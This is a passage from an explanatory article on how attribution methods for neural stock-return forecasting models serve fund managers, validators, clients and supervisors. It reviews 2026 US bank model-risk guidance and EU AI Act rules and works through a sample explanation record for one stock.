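Suppose a fund buys every stock with a forecast above 1.8%. The example stock (V = 2, M = 1) has a forecast of 2.5%, with 2.33 points attributed to value and 0.17 to momentum relative to the average stock. A manager with little time to check the data behind each purchase should therefore start with value. If the company has written off assets since the data supplier's last update and its corrected value score is 1, the forecast falls to 1.0% and the fund doesn't buy. An error of the same size in momentum would lower the forecast only to 2.0%, and the fund would still buy.

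The manager uses the attribution to find which inputs to check, but bases the decision to trade on the recalculated forecast. To decide how much to buy, the manager also needs a risk model and an estimate of trading costs.

Managers may also want to reject a forecast because its explanation looks odd. This is reasonable if they keep a record of the rejected stocks and later compare their returns with those of the stocks they bought. The record takes a long time to become informative. If rejected stocks do worse by 1 percentage point a month on average, and a single stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 independent rejections.

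### The validator

The validator decides whether to approve a model, restrict its use or send it back. An attribution is most useful to the validator when the model's results look too good. Suppose a data supplier overwrites old earnings figures with later corrections. A network trained on the corrected figures will do very well in a backtest because it uses figures nobody had at the time, and the backtest won't reveal the problem. An unusually large attribution to earnings gives the validator a reason to check when each figure became public, and then to retrain the network on the original figures.

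On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis (comparing forecasts with what happened) and ongoing monitoring. For conceptual soundness, it accepts that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory. This applies well to a return-forecasting network, which has little theory to evaluate. The guidance therefore gives attributions a place in validation but doesn't require them.

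The guidance also warns that a sound and accurate model can still be risky if a bank misuses it. Treating return attributions as a risk model, as Nakagawa and colleagues propose, could be such a misuse.

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of SR 26-2 with the earlier guidance, describes SR 26-2 as shorter and less specific. Banks and regulators had complained that examiners and firms applied the earlier guidance too rigidly.

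SR 26-2 covers non-generative AI but excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed the excluded types in a framework for examiners in November 2026. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, and confirms in a footnote that the April principles still apply to other models. A bank's return-forecasting network therefore stays under SR 26-2, while a language model that writes the commentary on its forecasts falls under the November framework. That framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks either, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

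### The client

A client deciding whether to invest in a fund, stay or leave may want to know whether it is doing what it promised. Attributions can prompt questions about this. For example, if a fund is sold as a value fund but momentum accounts for most of the gap between the forecasts for its long and short positions, the client should ask why.

A fund's holdings are better evidence of what it owns than the model's attributions are, since a stock with poor recent returns can still have a positive attribution to momentum. To find out why the fund lost money, the client needs an analysis of its actual returns, fees and trading costs rather than of the model's forecasts.

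For the stock with the 2.5% forecast, a manager could write: "The model forecasts 2.5% for this stock next month, compared with 0% for an average stock. Most of the difference comes from its low valuation." The attributions support both sentences, but not "We expect the stock to rise because it is undervalued", which adds a claim about the market.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, suggests that counterfactuals may serve ordinary customers better, for example by telling a rejected mortgage applicant how much less debt would have secured the loan. It also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, which is a good argument for reporting five factors to clients instead of 80 inputs.

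With the same momentum, the fund would not have bought the example stock if its value score had been below 1.53. The counterfactual for momentum is harder to state because there are two thresholds. With V held at 2, the forecast drops below the 1.8% cutoff when momentum falls below −0.4, but rises above it again when momentum falls below −1.6. A client who heard only about the first threshold would wrongly conclude that the fund avoids all recent losers. The manager should therefore recalculate the forecast over the full range before choosing a counterfactual to report.

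### The supervisor

A supervisor may have to decide whether to examine a firm more closely, restrict a model or respond to a risk that many firms share. If several large funds attribute their forecasts mainly to momentum, they may try to sell the same stocks at the same time. But attributions from different firms are hard to compare unless the firms use the same method and reference. The supervisor would have to specify both, and would still need the funds' holdings, borrowing and trading volumes to judge the risk of simultaneous selling.

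Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses in the methods that firms use to explain their models. The examples in the table come from the return models discussed so far.

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| An explanation may not match the model's behaviour | The basic LRP rule gives volatility no relevance when it acts only through a gate |
| Small changes in the input can change it drastically | Under gradient × input, value's attribution jumps by a point when the score moves from 0.99 to 1.01 |
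| It may not hold for a wider population | The Deep Factor Model's factor shares cover one month and the top fifth of stocks |
| There is no accepted measure of correctness | Value gets 3.0, 2.33 or 2.25 points of the same forecast, depending on the method |
| A misleading explanation can look plausible | A recent loser has a positive attribution to momentum |

The last weakness also leaves room for abuse, because a developer can make an explanation look acceptable while the model behaves otherwise.

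Existing guidance is awkward to apply to complex models because firms must manage their riskiest models most strictly, and a lack of explainability adds to a model's risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

They propose that supervisors allow some models that fall short of explainability standards, provided the shortfall is limited and the models perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, output monitoring, better data governance and human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions, and the firm would have to be ready to stop using an important model quickly. For models used to calculate a bank's regulatory capital, supervisors could limit the types of exposure covered or set a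 stricter minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

The performance condition would be hard for return forecasts to meet. Suppose a network's portfolio has a true annual Sharpe ratio 0.5 higher than a linear model's. If the two portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 16 years of results. With a true gap of 0.2, this takes about 100 years. A correlation of 0.9 cuts these figures to about 3 and 20 years. Few managers will have that much live evidence before they want to use a model, and a backtest is weaker evidence.

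Part of the paper's survey of national rules is out of date. It describes a 2021 OCC handbook that covered whether a model's level of explainability suited its use. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026, in a bulletin also titled *Model Risk Management* (2026), so US bank guidance now contains less on explanation than when the paper appeared. The bulletin also announced a planned request for information on how banks use AI.

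Models bought from outside suppliers are also difficult to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which about half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes the strictest position, that a bought model is not fit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. A fund that buys forecasts without access to the network cannot calculate LRP or integrated gradients. It can estimate Shapley values only if the supplier will run the model on altered inputs.

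### Rules for asset managers

Bank guidance does not cover most asset managers, although a manager owned by a large bank may have to follow the parent's policy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found only a few national authorities with model risk guidelines. The British guidelines, from 2023, apply to banks, and the Japanese guidelines, from 2021, were written for systemically important banks.

Asset managers have general duties that apply whatever model they use. EU law requires fund managers to measure and manage the risks of their positions, and to give clients information that is fair, clear and not misleading. The FCA's rules in the UK are similar. In Japan, investment managers owe their clients loyalty and the care of a prudent manager. None of these duties prescribes a method for explaining a return forecast, but a client report that presented an attribution as the cause of a price move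 could breach the requirement not to mislead.

The EU's AI Act adds detailed obligations for "high-risk" systems, which do not appear to include models that forecast stock returns. The relevant entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, whereas a return model rates companies. The financial example in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, is credit scoring that could deny someone a loan.

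The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 support the same reading. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), they count bank accounts, mortgages and ordinary loans as essential private services, but not the purchase of stocks and securities. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

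The answer could be different for a general forecasting platform. Under the draft, a platform marketed for almost any purpose may be classed as high-risk, even if the supplier's terms of service exclude high-risk uses. A supplier of return forecasts should therefore describe the intended use consistently in its contracts, manuals and advertising.

Firms whose systems do qualify have more time than they once expected. The European Parliament adopted a package of changes in June 2026, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the package for delaying the rules without fixing the law.

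Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Ranking company shares for a fund is not normally such a decision, though an automated adviser that decides what a particular client may buy comes closer. Some finance researchers read European law more broadly. In *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025) cite Article 22 and the AI Act as establishing a right to explanation, and infer that trading systems need to provide explanations.

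### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

Few experiments in finance address this question, and none appears to have tested whether attributions help people judge monthly stock return forecasts. Proposals for more readable explanations go beyond the evidence. Isufaj and colleagues, for instance, argue that traders would trust a system more if it presented its explanations as rules, but they do not test this with traders.

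A demonstration by Isufaj and colleagues shows why a test is needed. They gave ChatGPT 5 Thinking a chart of Bitcoin prices and asked for a seven-day forecast with reasons. It cited rising lows and several levels at which buyers had stepped in before, and gave a 60% probability to a price of $108,500–$114,500 and 25% to a rise to $114,500–$115,500. The price ended near $117,000, above both ranges. The paper nevertheless calls the direction correct and puts the error at 1.3%, which is the distance from the top of the less likely range. The reasons sound competent, but a reader could not have used them to tell that the forecast would miss.

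An experiment would have to distinguish better judgement from greater confidence. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same forecasts, some with a planted fault such as an out-of-date valuation, and show attributions to only one group. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Group | Sound forecasts accepted | Faulty forecasts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No attributions | 60% | 60% |
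| Attributions, if they improve judgement | 75% | 40% |
| Attributions, if they only raise confidence | 75% | 75% |

A third group should see attributions for a different stock. If these raise acceptance as much as the correct ones, the analysts are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Planted faults are a better basis for scoring analysts than next month's returns, which would mostly measure luck. With a correlation of 0.06 between forecasts and returns, a forecast correctly predicts whether a stock will do better or worse than average only about 52% of the time. An experiment would need about 5,400 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss.

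### Explain the model, simplify it or limit it

People who accept that networks are hard to understand disagree about what to do. Some would use the most accurate model and explain it afterwards. This is already common. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods. International guidance for insurance supervisors also suggests allowing complex models if firms use tools such as Shapley values, while recognising their limits. This approach lets the manager keep whatever the network has learned, but the explanation is a second calculation and can be wrong about the model.

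Others would start with a model that needs no separate explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that methods such as SHAP can misrepresent the model they explain. One alternative is a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Each curve shows directly what its input contributes to the forecast.

The small network shows how much accuracy this might lose. If value and momentum are independent and normally distributed, the best linear approximation reproduces about 58% of the variance in the network's forecasts, and the best additive model about 92%. For the stock with the 2.5% forecast, the additive model starts from the average forecast of 0.48%, adds 1.61 points for value, subtracts 0.04 for momentum and arrives at 2.05%. This is 0.45 points too low because the additive model cannot represent the extra return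 the network forecasts for stocks that are both cheap and rising.

Whether that loss matters depends on whether the interaction is real, which is the main point of disagreement. Gu, Kelly and Xiu credit interactions with the success of their networks. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have argued that complex models don't always predict better. Naviglio and Lillo's six-constant formula beat their network for most stocks. Simple models can have problems with explanations too, since refitting a linear regression can shift weight between correlated inputs.

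A third group would care more about the model's results than about how it works. Isufaj and colleagues use one network to predict whether a price will rise or fall and a second to judge whether that prediction is reliable. The system trades only when the second network classifies the prediction as reliable. On a fund that tracks the S&P 500, they report fewer false signals, but the system also misses more real moves and trades less often. They also suggest adding written rules, so that a manager could report that the system blocked a trade because volatility was above a safe threshold. Such a rule explains exactly why the system didn't trade, but not why the first network made its forecast.

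Outcome testing is slow. A portfolio with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns before its expected Sharpe ratio is twice the standard error. Limits work much faster. A fund can cap the size of each position, its exposure to each factor and its daily turnover, and halt trading when too many inputs are missing. These limits protect the client even if every explanation is wrong, but they don't test whether the forecasts are worth trading on.

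The case for starting with a simple model seems stronger for monthly return forecasts than in fields where complex models have a large and quickly measurable advantage. A manager could reasonably begin with a penalised linear or additive model and adopt a network only if it does better after costs, over several test periods and random seeds. The network would then need attributions to find faulty data and describe the forecasts, and limits to contain the damage from undetected errors.

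### An explanation record for the example stock

A manager can put the evidence on one page and give the same record to all four users. Filling one in for the example stock requires a range across retraining. The small network was built by hand, so suppose that training it with four other seeds gives networks of the same form,

forecast = a·ReLU(V + M − b) + c·ReLU(V − M)

with slightly different values of a, b and c. Network 1 is the original.

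| Network | a | b | c | Forecast | Value | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5% | +2.33 | +0.17 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.5% | +2.60 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.6% | +2.27 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5% | +2.07 | +0.43 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4% | +2.40 | 0.00 |

The forecasts differ by at most 0.2 points, but momentum's attribution changes sign. The completed record looks like this:

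| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Forecast of 2.5% for next month, from network 1 alone |
| Inputs | Value score 2, momentum score 1 |
| Reference | The average stock, with both scores 0 and a forecast of 0% |
| Method | Integrated gradients, calculated exactly |
| Attributions | Value +2.33 points, momentum +0.17 points |
| Comparison with another method | Shapley values, same reference: value +2.25, momentum +0.25 |
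| Tests passed | The attributions add up to 2.5. Replacing value first lowers the forecast by 2.5 points, against an average of 1.5 in random order. Randomising the output weights changes the attributions to +0.67 and −1.67 |
| Tests not done | Training on shuffled returns; other training periods; accuracy on later returns |
| Range across retraining | Five seeds: forecast 2.4% to 2.6%, value +2.07 to +2.60, momentum −0.10 to +0.43 |
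| Effect of another reference | Compared with a sector that has risen strongly (V = 0, M = 2), value stays at +2.33 and momentum becomes −0.83 |
| Supported claim | Compared with the average stock, value accounts for most of this forecast in all five networks |
| Claims not supported | Momentum reliably raises this forecast. One more unit of momentum would add 0.17 points (it would add 0.5). Value accounts for 93% of the stock's risk. The stock will return 2.5%. Low valuations cause high returns |
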